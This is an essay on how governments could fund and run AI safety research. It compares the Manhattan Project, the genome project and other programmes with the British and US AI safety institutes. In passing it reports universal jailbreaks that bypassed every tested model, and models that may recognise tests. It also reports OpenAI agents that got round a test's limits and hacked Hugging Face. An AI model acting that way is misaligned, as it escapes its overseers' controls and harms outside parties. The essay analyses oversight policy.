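Most of these people worked for companies or universities. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, and Grumman built the lunar lander. But the government also employed people who could judge the work. NASA's engineers had designed rockets themselves, so they had a good chance of noticing when a contractor was in trouble. They still missed some dangers, and in January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts.

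Nobody knew at first how best to make fuel for a bomb, so the Manhattan Project paid for enriched uranium and plutonium at the same time, much as Arrow later advised. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium would not work in the simplest bomb design, and Los Alamos reorganised within weeks to work on a harder one. This flexibility was expensive, and the project cost $2.2 billion in the prices of the time, about 15 times the original estimate. According to its director, General Leslie Groves, congressional leaders gave the project what amounted to a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about it.

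Neither the Manhattan Project nor the Apollo programme had a commercial rival, and the government was the only customer for each. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who point out that neither programme's success depended on many people and companies adopting a new technology. AI safety research does depend on adoption, because a method for detecting deceptive models does little good until developers use it.

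NASA published much of what it learned, while the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from the public and most of Congress. Soviet spies obtained the bomb design anyway. The Manhattan Project was also hard to stop. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else carried on. This supports the earlier doubt about whether officials in an AI programme would stop if they had good reason to.

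The project did include one early piece of research on a possible global catastrophe. In 1942 some physicists worried that a bomb might start a nuclear reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and so would die out. They could answer the question on paper because they understood the physics. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of how an AI model will behave after training.

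### Testing nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), but has observed a moratorium since 1992. Under a programme called stockpile stewardship, government-funded laboratories have since had to judge whether ageing weapons would still work, without detonating any. AI safety researchers have a similar problem, because they want to know how a model would behave in a disaster without causing one.

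Stewardship scientists take weapons apart and look for decaying components. They also compress plutonium with explosives in experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, and use lasers to recreate some of the conditions inside an explosion. They put the measurements into computer models and compare the models with records of the old tests.

The state owns the nuclear weapons and the laboratories, so there are no private rivals and most results are secret. Los Alamos and Livermore still compete to some extent, because both design weapons and review each other's work. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories report on the condition of the stockpile and whether a nuclear test is necessary, and the law requires teams inside the laboratories to challenge their conclusions. Outsiders with security clearances can also check the work. In 2006 JASON, an independent group of scientists,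 reviewed the laboratories' research on how plutonium ages and agreed that most types of bomb core should last for at least 100 years.

The NNSA, the federal agency in charge of the weapons, told Congress in testimony on its 2026 budget that the stockpile remained "safe, secure, reliable, and effective". The agency was judging its own programme, and politicians have periodically debated whether stewardship is enough. Nobody can be completely sure without a test explosion. Still, the programme is good evidence that a state can keep a large group of experts working on an unprofitable safety problem for more than 30 years.

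It would be harder to do the same for AI. Nuclear scientists have data from more than a thousand real explosions, and the weapon designs they study change slowly. AI testers have no record of catastrophes to draw on, and they get a new model to test every few months. Stewardship is also expensive, although research is only part of the expense. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration requested $27.44 billion to develop, produce, certify and maintain warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

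Even with a military budget, this programme has trouble maintaining its facilities. In 2022 the NNSA found that the laboratories' most important experimental facilities were 20 years old on average. It later listed 46 investments in facilities but did not fully assess the cost of the necessary staff and equipment, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors.

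### Reactor safety and the Atomic Energy Commission

The US government looked after its weapons carefully but had a worse record with civilian reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's work, and research on nuclear electricity became one of its main activities. From 1954 the commission also licensed private power stations, so it was promoting the industry, regulating it and paying for research into its dangers at the same time.

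These jobs conflicted. In the mid-1960s the commission's experts estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 45,000 people, and the commission kept the estimate from the public until 1973. Small experiments in Idaho in the early 1970s suggested that emergency cooling water might fail to reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified they doubted its safety rules. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge laboratory and had pressed the commission about safety, lost his job in 1973.

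The US Atomic Energy Commission employed plenty of experts but wanted reassuring answers from them. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office and moving the development of nuclear energy to a separate agency.

Research continued after the split, and some results were reassuring. In 1978 researchers cut off the normal cooling of a small test reactor in Idaho, and the core stayed cooler than they had predicted. The old commission might have kept more public trust if it had run such tests earlier and been open about its doubts.

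Good research did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. A federal study published in 1975 had warned that small leaks and human errors could matter more than the large pipe breaks that dominated the safety debate. In 1977, a valve had also stuck open at an Ohio plant, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but the warning from that incident never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Without a shared incident database, AI developers could likewise fail to learn from one another's incidents.

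### How ARPANET became civilian infrastructure

The defence agency now called DARPA funded ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. In the 1960s the agency was paying for expensive computers at several universities, and its managers had the modest goal of letting researchers at one site use a machine at another. The company Bolt Beranek and Newman won the contract to build the connecting equipment, and four sites were online by the end of 1969.

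DARPA's managers had worked in computer research and could judge the proposals themselves. They had little competition, because the telephone company AT&T doubted that the technology would work well and later declined to take over the network. It was easy to check whether messages arrived. People soon found uses nobody had planned, and by 1973 email made up about three-quarters of the network's traffic.

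The network could spread beyond the military because its designers published the technical rules for connecting to it, which anyone could use for free. DARPA also paid programmers at Berkeley to build the rules into an operating system that many universities used. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network. The National Science Foundation then built a larger network for universities, and private companies took over the main connections in 1995.

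This is the most encouraging precedent for the infrastructure model. It suggests that who provides the money may matter less than whether outsiders can read and use the results. But ARPANET's designers assumed users would mostly trust one another and did little to protect the machines from attack. In November 1988 a student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled perhaps 6,000 of them, around a tenth of the internet. DARPA quickly paid for an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, where experts collected reports of security flaws and warned other users. A shared facility for AI safety would need a similar centre from the start.

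### The Human Genome Project and its private rival

Unlike these programmes, the Human Genome Project had a strong commercial competitor. It began in 1990 under the US National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, and aimed to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, an official history by the institute that led the work, puts the total cost at about $3 billion. Twenty universities and research centres in six countries did the sequencing. Anyone could measure how much of the genome remained to be sequenced, but people could still disagree about when the project was finished. The "essentially complete" version of 2003 covered 92% of the genome, and researchers filled the last gaps in 2022.

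In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter founded Celera, a company that planned to sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to its data. According to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, the public project had taken 11 years to sequence less than 15% of the genome, and sped up only when Celera appeared. That percentage understates the public scientists' progress, because they had spent much of the time on maps and better methods. In response to Celera's challenge, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. American spending on the project rose from $304 million in 1998 to $437 million in 2003, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

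Unlike Celera, the public scientists had a rule, agreed at a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, that they would put new DNA sequences online for free, normally within 24 hours. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces this practice to biologists who studied a small worm and had shared unfinished data to find mistakes and coordinate their work. Some leaders of the genome project also hoped to stop companies from patenting genes. Germany, Japan and France had policies that conflicted with daily release, and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. The National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, could insist on the rule because together they paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

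Celera said it would release its data every three months. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* reports that when the public scientists objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". Both sides published drafts of the genome in February 2001. The public project's daily releases had helped everyone, including Celera, which could use them alongside its own data.

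### What Celera's restrictions cost

Between 2001 and 2003, Celera used contracts to restrict the use of genes that it had sequenced and the public project had not. Academic scientists could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to redistribute it or develop a product had to make a deal with the company. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it.

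Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this history to test whether private ownership slows later research. Her data covered 27,882 genes, of which Celera had temporarily held 1,682. She first compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year.

| Average by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
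| Share of genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison may exaggerate the harm. The public project had targeted some medically important genes first, so Celera may have been left with less interesting ones. Williams found some evidence of this in the number of papers about each gene before 2001. When she adjusted for that difference, Celera's genes still had about 20% to 30% less subsequent research and product development.

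For her second test, Williams followed the same genes from year to year, using the equation

y = gene effect + year effect + β × C + error.

Here y is the number of papers about a gene in a given year. C equals 1 while Celera alone has the gene's sequence and 0 once the sequence is public. The gene effect accounts for some genes always being more interesting than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all genes, such as a larger research budget. Williams estimated β at −0.11, so Celera's restrictions reduced research on each gene by about one paper every nine years. Because most genes attract very little research, this was about 45% of the yearly average.

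Her third test used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest did not predict which came first. Scientists were soon publishing similar numbers of new papers on the two groups. But for years afterwards, they knew of fewer links between the later genes and diseases or other traits. The extra year of restrictions appears to have set back research on those genes by about a year, which scientists never made up.

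The three tests give fairly similar results, so the evidence that Celera's restrictions did harm is strong. But Celera's competition may have given scientists the whole genome sooner, so the world would not necessarily have been better off without the company. Williams suggests that a government could have kept the benefit of that competition by paying Celera a lump sum to make its data public.

The result may not apply to every kind of ownership. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research. One possible reason is that a patent application discloses the discovery to everyone, while Celera controlled access to its data by contract. AI companies also control access to their models by contract, so Celera's case is probably the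 closer comparison. A government could follow Williams's suggestion by paying a company to open a valuable safety tool or dataset, instead of developing a copy.

### The share set aside for ethics research

The genome project also reserved money to study its own effects on society. James Watson, its first director at the National Institutes of Health, promised this in 1988. The share began at 3% of his centre's budget and reached 5% in 1991, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. In *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) put the budget for this research at about $22 million in 2020. They credit the research with contributing to several laws, including a 2008 law against genetic discrimination.

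The programme's independence was less secure than its budget. In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed a plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, who chaired the working group on ethics, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering. An outside review recommended restructuring the group, and its remaining members resigned too. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked," so he may never have wanted a strong critic.

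A similar rule might require a public AI programme to spend at least 5% of its budget on safety. That would protect the spending from yearly budget fights, but the programme's director might prefer research that caused no trouble. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes a 5% share for independent ethics research on geoengineering, partly because of criticism that researchers inside the genome project could not judge it freely. The money for AI safety could likewise go to a separate body that chose the projects and decided what to publish.

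### Whether the genome project is a better model than the bomb

Lilian Coral thinks comparing AI with nuclear weapons is counterproductive. In an essay summarised in New America's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (2024), she recommends the Human Genome Project as a model and wants universities, national laboratories and companies around the world to work together on AI's benefits instead of hoarding access. Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity* (2023) calls for a publicly funded AI project on the same model, so that one or two companies don't control the technology.

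The comparison works well for safety knowledge that becomes more useful as more people see it. Daily data release shows that public funders can make openness a condition of funding, even among competitive scientists in several countries. The comparison works less well for powerful AI models, because a published DNA sequence can be misused but cannot write a computer virus or carry out instructions. Coral and Real World Data Science focus mainly on who benefits from AI, and a shared project to spread those benefits could neglect safety.

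A closer equivalent to the genome project would be a public collection of AI models with faults planted by researchers, such as lying about one subject. The researchers would record how they created each fault, and other teams would try to find it. Like the genome sequence, the collection would have a measurable size and help many later projects. It would not show how to make a model safe, just as the genome sequence did not cure any disease.

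### Famous successes and expensive failures

*The Science of Moonshots* (Mohsin, 2026), a review published by the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that large programmes need a clear goal and a clear way of reaching it. Apollo had both, because someone had already orbited the Earth when President Kennedy announced it. The European Union's Human Brain Project had a clear goal, to simulate an entire human brain on a computer, but no clear way of reaching it. The project advanced neuroscience, but it ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without achieving that goal.

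Mohsin also stresses organisation. The genome project's leaders planned for years before it began, gave research centres five-year grants, and kept going when Watson resigned in 1992. She recommends that large programmes include researchers who study whether the programme is working, and that their leaders have the authority to take risks and a clear duty to deliver.

This is sensible advice, but Mohsin admits that evidence about such programmes is limited. Her main test is also easier to apply in hindsight. When the genome project began, many scientists objected that existing methods could not sequence a whole genome, much as critics later objected to the Human Brain Project. The difference was that the genome project's leaders first paid for better methods, and researchers developed them. This is another reason to follow Arrow's advice in alignment research and support several approaches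 instead of announcing a date for solving the problem.

People also remember the programmes that succeeded. If every famous success had a clear goal, that shows little until someone checks how many failures had one too. Inside Science describes one failure, the Human Genome Diversity Project, which aimed to study small and remote populations and collapsed after indigenous rights activists objected that it might exploit them.

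The American synthetic fuels programme had a very clear goal, which was to produce the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation after oil prices jumped in 1979, and initially made about $20 billion available to help companies make oil and gas substitutes from coal and shale. Then oil prices fell, and the fuels could not compete. The corporation closed in 1986, having spent only a small part of the money and produced very little fuel. A separate federal loan guarantee for a coal gas plant in North Dakota left the government with a debt of about $1.5 billion when the owners defaulted. The government later sold the plant for $85 million and a share of future profits.

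The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research, and noted that only energy research had to produce things that private buyers wanted. Energy research was also supposed to protect the environment and reduce dependence on any one fuel. AI safety research resembles energy research because companies will weigh a safety method against its cost and its effect on their products. A government may therefore need to require companies to use the results, as well as fund the research.

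Synthetic fuels were partly insurance against an oil shortage, so low oil prices don't prove that the programme was foolish. Likewise, the absence of a catastrophe wouldn't prove that AI safety research was a waste. But the synthetic fuels programme committed itself to large plants whose value depended on one forecast. An AI safety programme could make a similar mistake by spending most of its budget on equipment that suits only today's models.

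Estimates of a programme's economic return also need care. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* cites a consultancy's finding that $5.4 billion of public investment in the genome project generated nearly $1 trillion of economic output, or $178 for every dollar. Some of that output would have existed without the public project, because Celera was also sequencing the genome. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* points out that estimates of what knowledge adds to the economy depend heavily on how the model is designed.

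### AI safety beside the earlier programmes

| Programme | Could anyone define the goal? | Who had the expertise? | Private rivals? | Did it share its results? | How could people check success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | The state and its contractors | No | No | A test explosion |
| Apollo | Yes | The state and its contractors | No | Many of them | Astronauts landed and returned |
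| Stockpile stewardship | Mostly | State-owned laboratories | No | Mostly not | Experiments, models and expert review, but no explosions |
| Reactor safety research before 1974 | Partly | State-owned laboratories and reactor makers | No, but the state was promoting the industry | Not always | Experiments, then years of operation |
| ARPANET | Yes | DARPA's managers and contractors | Hardly any | Yes | People used it |
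| Human Genome Project | Yes | Publicly funded scientists, then Celera too | Yes | Yes, usually within a day | Share of the genome sequenced, and its accuracy |
| Synthetic fuels | Yes | Mostly companies | Yes, ordinary oil producers | Partly | Barrels produced, and their price |
| AI safety research | For some parts, but not for alignment as a whole | Mostly AI companies | Companies do the same research and own the models | Partly | Tests, which a model may recognise |

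The column on expertise should worry governments most. In the programmes that succeeded, the state already employed or funded many of the best people in the field, or could recruit them quickly. Physicists joined the Manhattan Project because there was a war, and few companies were competing for them. The genome project could respond to Celera within months because by 1998 it already had trained staff, working laboratories and eight years of data. A government that started a large AI safety programme today would have to recruit from companies that pay more and have better models.

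## Whether government institutes can do the work

The British and American governments announced AI safety institutes in the same week of November 2023, and so began competing with AI companies for staff. Both governments have since renamed their institutes, which now look very different from each other.

| | British institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, before an increase announced in October 2026 | $10 million |
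| Leadership | Two directors | An acting director, who also runs the parent agency |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Public reports | Regular | Stopped in 2026 |
| Position in government | Inside a department, with close ties to the prime minister's office | Inside the Commerce Department, with staff reportedly asked to report informally to the White House |

The United States has most of the leading AI companies, so this is the opposite of what one might expect.

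### How Britain built its institute

In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes him recalling that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". His government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the institute that November.

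The government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that it set up the institute because people were learning to build powerful AI faster than they were learning to make it safe, and the first step was to understand what the systems could do. The institute would test models, do its own research and share what it learned, but it would not be a regulator.

The British institute's budget has grown since Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the 2025 review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, or £60 million a year if spread over four years. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), implies a similar annual figure of $80 million, since it put the US center's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

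HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in October. How much this adds per year depends on how long the money has to last. If it covers the same years as the £240 million, the institute's budget will rise by half, to about 12 times the US center's.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. It has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but much less than a frontier AI company can pay.

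Some good researchers will evidently accept lower pay to work for a government. One attraction may be the chance to test unreleased models from several rival companies, which no company can offer its own staff. But the institute's team of a hundred is small compared with Apollo or the Manhattan Project, so its success doesn't show that a government could recruit thousands of researchers on the same terms.

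### What the institute has found

The institute had tested more than 30 frontier AI systems by the end of 2025, according to *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025). One set of tests measures the longest hacking task a model can finish without help, based on how long the task would take a human expert.

The institute first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If the length doubles every d months, then in a year it grows by a factor of

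2^(12/d).

The length of the tasks AI systems can complete grows about 2.8-fold a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.3-fold if it doubles every five months. Systems that start at tasks that take an expert one hour would reach eight-hour tasks after two years at the slower rate and 28-hour tasks at the faster one.

The AI Security Institute describes these tests as a "narrow cyber suite", and a model that does well on them might still fail against a company whose staff notice the attack and respond. Repeating similar tests for several years is still useful, and a series of short grants would be unlikely to support it. The repeated tests also give ministers a trend that doesn't depend on which tests each company chooses.

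The institute's testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. They needed minutes to find one for an earlier model and several hours for a later one, about 40 times as long. But *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work might deter a casual user, but not a well-funded group.

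The institute can also work quickly. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos and found the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Without that work, they would have had to rely more on Anthropic's own account of the model.

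In March 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that the gap between what AI can do and what developers can do to control it was growing fast. Besides testing, the institute therefore conducts and funds research on better safeguards, partly through the Alignment Project. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

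This is good evidence that government employees can test frontier models. It is weaker evidence that they can invent ways to make models safe, because the institute's best-known results measure how dangerous models are, and it pays outside researchers for much of the alignment work it supports.

### The directors' letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the institute's two directors sent the prime minister a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

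They believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that they knew of no reliable evidence that the techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

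Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. After quoting the directors on recursive self-improvement, Burnham said that the prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the letter, but the transcript shows that it was Burnham's. The directors had been more cautious in that passage.

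The episode shows that the institute has influence, though perhaps less than it might appear to have. Burnham told the committee that he had also been talking to AI companies and other leaders, and had taken considerable advice before speaking. He was probably already preparing to change the government's position, so the letter may have supported his decision rather more than caused it.

Burnham also decided when the public would see the letter. He asked the institute to publish it that afternoon, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A prime minister who disliked the directors' conclusions might have kept them private.

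Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may have been a mistake by a busy office, but a committee that has to ask for a meeting is in a weak position to judge whether the institute spends its money well.

### How the US center lost its leader and its public voice

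The US center did useful work on a small budget. In late 2024 it and the British institute jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. In 2025 the center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When its testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

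The center has since become much less stable. According to ABC News, officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent agency has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its reports, and in August Congress started asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked to have the center's staff report to it informally. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

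Critics fear that the White House will let politics influence judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will make the policy. Others think the change could help the center. President Trump has mostly left AI companies alone, and a small office that has his advisers' attention might get more influence and money.

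A research body can be close to a national leader and still publish, as the British institute has. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI before becoming a director, and in May 2026 Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. These ties probably helped the institute get money and attention, but they could also make its staff reluctant to embarrass the government.

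When the Associated Press reported in November, the center had not gained a permanent director, a larger budget or permission to publish. This makes the hopeful reading of the American change harder to believe. The new arrangement can't have caused the center to stop publishing, because that happened months earlier, but the two may both have come from a wish for closer political control.

### What Congress might pay

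Congress gave the center up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Roll Call reports that Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, although Obernolte called the amount "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million a year and another to remove a limit on how many top technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount of money or number of experts.

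At $100 million a year, the center would have had a budget similar to the British institute's. At $20 million a year, it would get $120 million over six years, less than Britain's October increase of £120 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and the money comes from separate spending bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the bill that funds the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, NASA and other agencies. The statement supports AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the center's parent agency, as one of several fields that could make the country more competitive. The center's current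 $10 million is about 1/8,000 of the bill's total. Congress could increase it tenfold without much effect on the rest of the budget, so the center's funding is probably low more because of priorities than because money is short.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government is willing to spend much more on using AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, largely through the Energy Department's national laboratories. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will pay for research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities.

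Much of this may not be extra money for science. The government will draw it from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The National Science Foundation also pays for the National AI Research Resource, so Genesis could compete for funds with a programme that some safety researchers use.

*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes 12 awards worth $159 million, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects. At least nine of the 12 use AI for other sciences and do not study AI safety. One team will simulate a fusion device, another will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and a third will design microchips for extreme cold and high radiation.

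A few Genesis projects may still produce useful safety knowledge. For example, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is leading a project that would let AI design and run particle accelerators. Its engineers will need to know when the AI is likely to make a mistake, and a method for predicting this might work elsewhere. But that knowledge would be a by-product, and Genesis is not known to reserve part of its budget for safety the way the genome project did for ethics.

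The 12 awards average about $13 million each, more than the US center receives in a year, although an award may last several years. If the government reserved 1% of the $5 billion for safety research, it would provide $50 million, five times the center's annual budget. The national laboratories would be a sensible place to spend some of it because they have large computers, secure buildings and long experience of assessing weapons they can't test.

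Changes to American science funding could also make public grants for safety research less independent. The White House budget office has proposed rules under which political appointees, not scientific reviewers, would choose which proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that the present system funds too few groundbreaking ideas and that National Science Foundation awards would still depend on merit. He may be right that reviewers are too cautious, but an appointee who wants a particular answer about AI risk could choose researchers likely to give it.

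### Testing by invitation

Neither government has a general legal power to examine a model before release. Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are non-binding statements of intent. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

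A company might have a good reason to withhold a model, such as an American export control or a fear of theft. But the institute still loses access, and may lose it just when a model is dangerous enough to need testing most.

The British institute also depends on the US government. Manthorpe reports in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable alarmed AI specialists in other countries, who urged their own governments to act. A foreign institute could not protect itself from such a decision by raising pay or hiring more skilled staff. It would need an agreement with Washington as well as with the companies.

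American officials have more power over the companies, but the testing scheme in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary too. Testers get a model for at most 30 days, which is long enough for automated tests but too short for a three-month trial with human volunteers. If testers find a serious problem on the 25th day, the company has five days to fix it unless it chooses to delay the release.

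The US center doesn't choose the models either; the NSA's director does. Officials can use export controls to pull back a model they consider dangerous, as the administration did with Fable. But they need reliable test results to know when to use them, and a company under threat of such a ban may be less willing to volunteer information about its model's problems.

In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. A well-funded testing center could do this if the companies gave it access.

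In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. The chair of the Commons science committee then asked ministers, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham in November, also complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

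Burnham wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. So far he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. They can decline, so the institute's ability to do its job still depends on the companies it evaluates.

### The biosecurity laboratory's free AI

A public body can also depend on companies for its tools. Britain's October package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If the companies provide the full amount, the credits' nominal value will be twice the public funding.

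Credits are worth less to the laboratory than cash, because it can't use them to hire a biologist or buy a sequencing machine, and some may go unused. They probably cost the companies less than £200 million, because companies charge more than it costs them to run a model. For example, if each £1 of credit cost 40p to provide, the full offer would cost them £80 million. Even so, the credits could free up much of the laboratory's budget, which it might otherwise have spent on AI.

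The laboratory's main job is to watch for dangerous organisms, not to decide whether OpenAI's models are safe to release, so its conflict of interest is smaller than the British institute's would be if companies supplied two-thirds of its resources. But its scientists will learn a lot about what AI can do in biology. Officials may want their advice on whether a model could help someone make a virus, and the laboratory would then be judging its own suppliers.

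The government could reduce this problem by keeping those judgements in the institute and paying for them with tax money. It could also require the laboratory to store its data and software in a form that works with any developer's model. Otherwise, a laboratory that spent three years building its systems around one company's models would find it expensive to switch when the free credits ran out.

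### Learning from two cases

The two bodies differ in so many ways that a simple comparison can't show why one has done better. The British institute has more money, steadier leadership and more interested prime ministers, and any of these could have led to the others. For example, a prime minister who cared about AI safety might have increased the institute's budget and helped it recruit.

The US center's own history is more informative because fewer things changed. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year and again for 2026, and it stayed within the same parent agency. It published tests in 2024 and 2025 but stopped in 2026. Its small budget explains why it did less than the British institute, but can't easily explain why it stopped publishing them. The change of political leadership is a more likely cause, though the departure of experienced staff may have contributed.

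More money alone would therefore not fix the center's problems. A law could give its director a fixed term and require it to publish its results unless there was a specific security reason not to. Britain's institute has no such protection either. It has survived three prime ministers and a change of governing party, which is encouraging, but none of those prime ministers seems to have wanted it to stop. A harder test would come if it found a serious fault in a model from a company the government was trying to attract to Britain.

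One success disproves the claim that governments cannot test frontier AI, but it doesn't show that most governments could. London already had many AI researchers, partly because Google DeepMind is based there, and an early start gave the institute relationships that a newcomer would lack.

It is also hard to tell how much safer the British institute has made anyone. The time needed to find a jailbreak increased, but the companies might have strengthened their safeguards without the institute's help. Better evidence would be a list of the serious faults the institute reported to each company and what the company did about them before releasing the model. The institute could publish that list after a year's delay, when most of the faults would no longer help an attacker.

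## Which countries should pay

If the British institute finds a fault in an American chatbot and the company fixes it, the chatbot becomes safer for people in every country, although British taxpayers paid for the test. This problem is rare with defence and roads. An air force mainly protects the country that pays for it, and a road mainly serves the people who live near it, so one government can tax most of the people who benefit.

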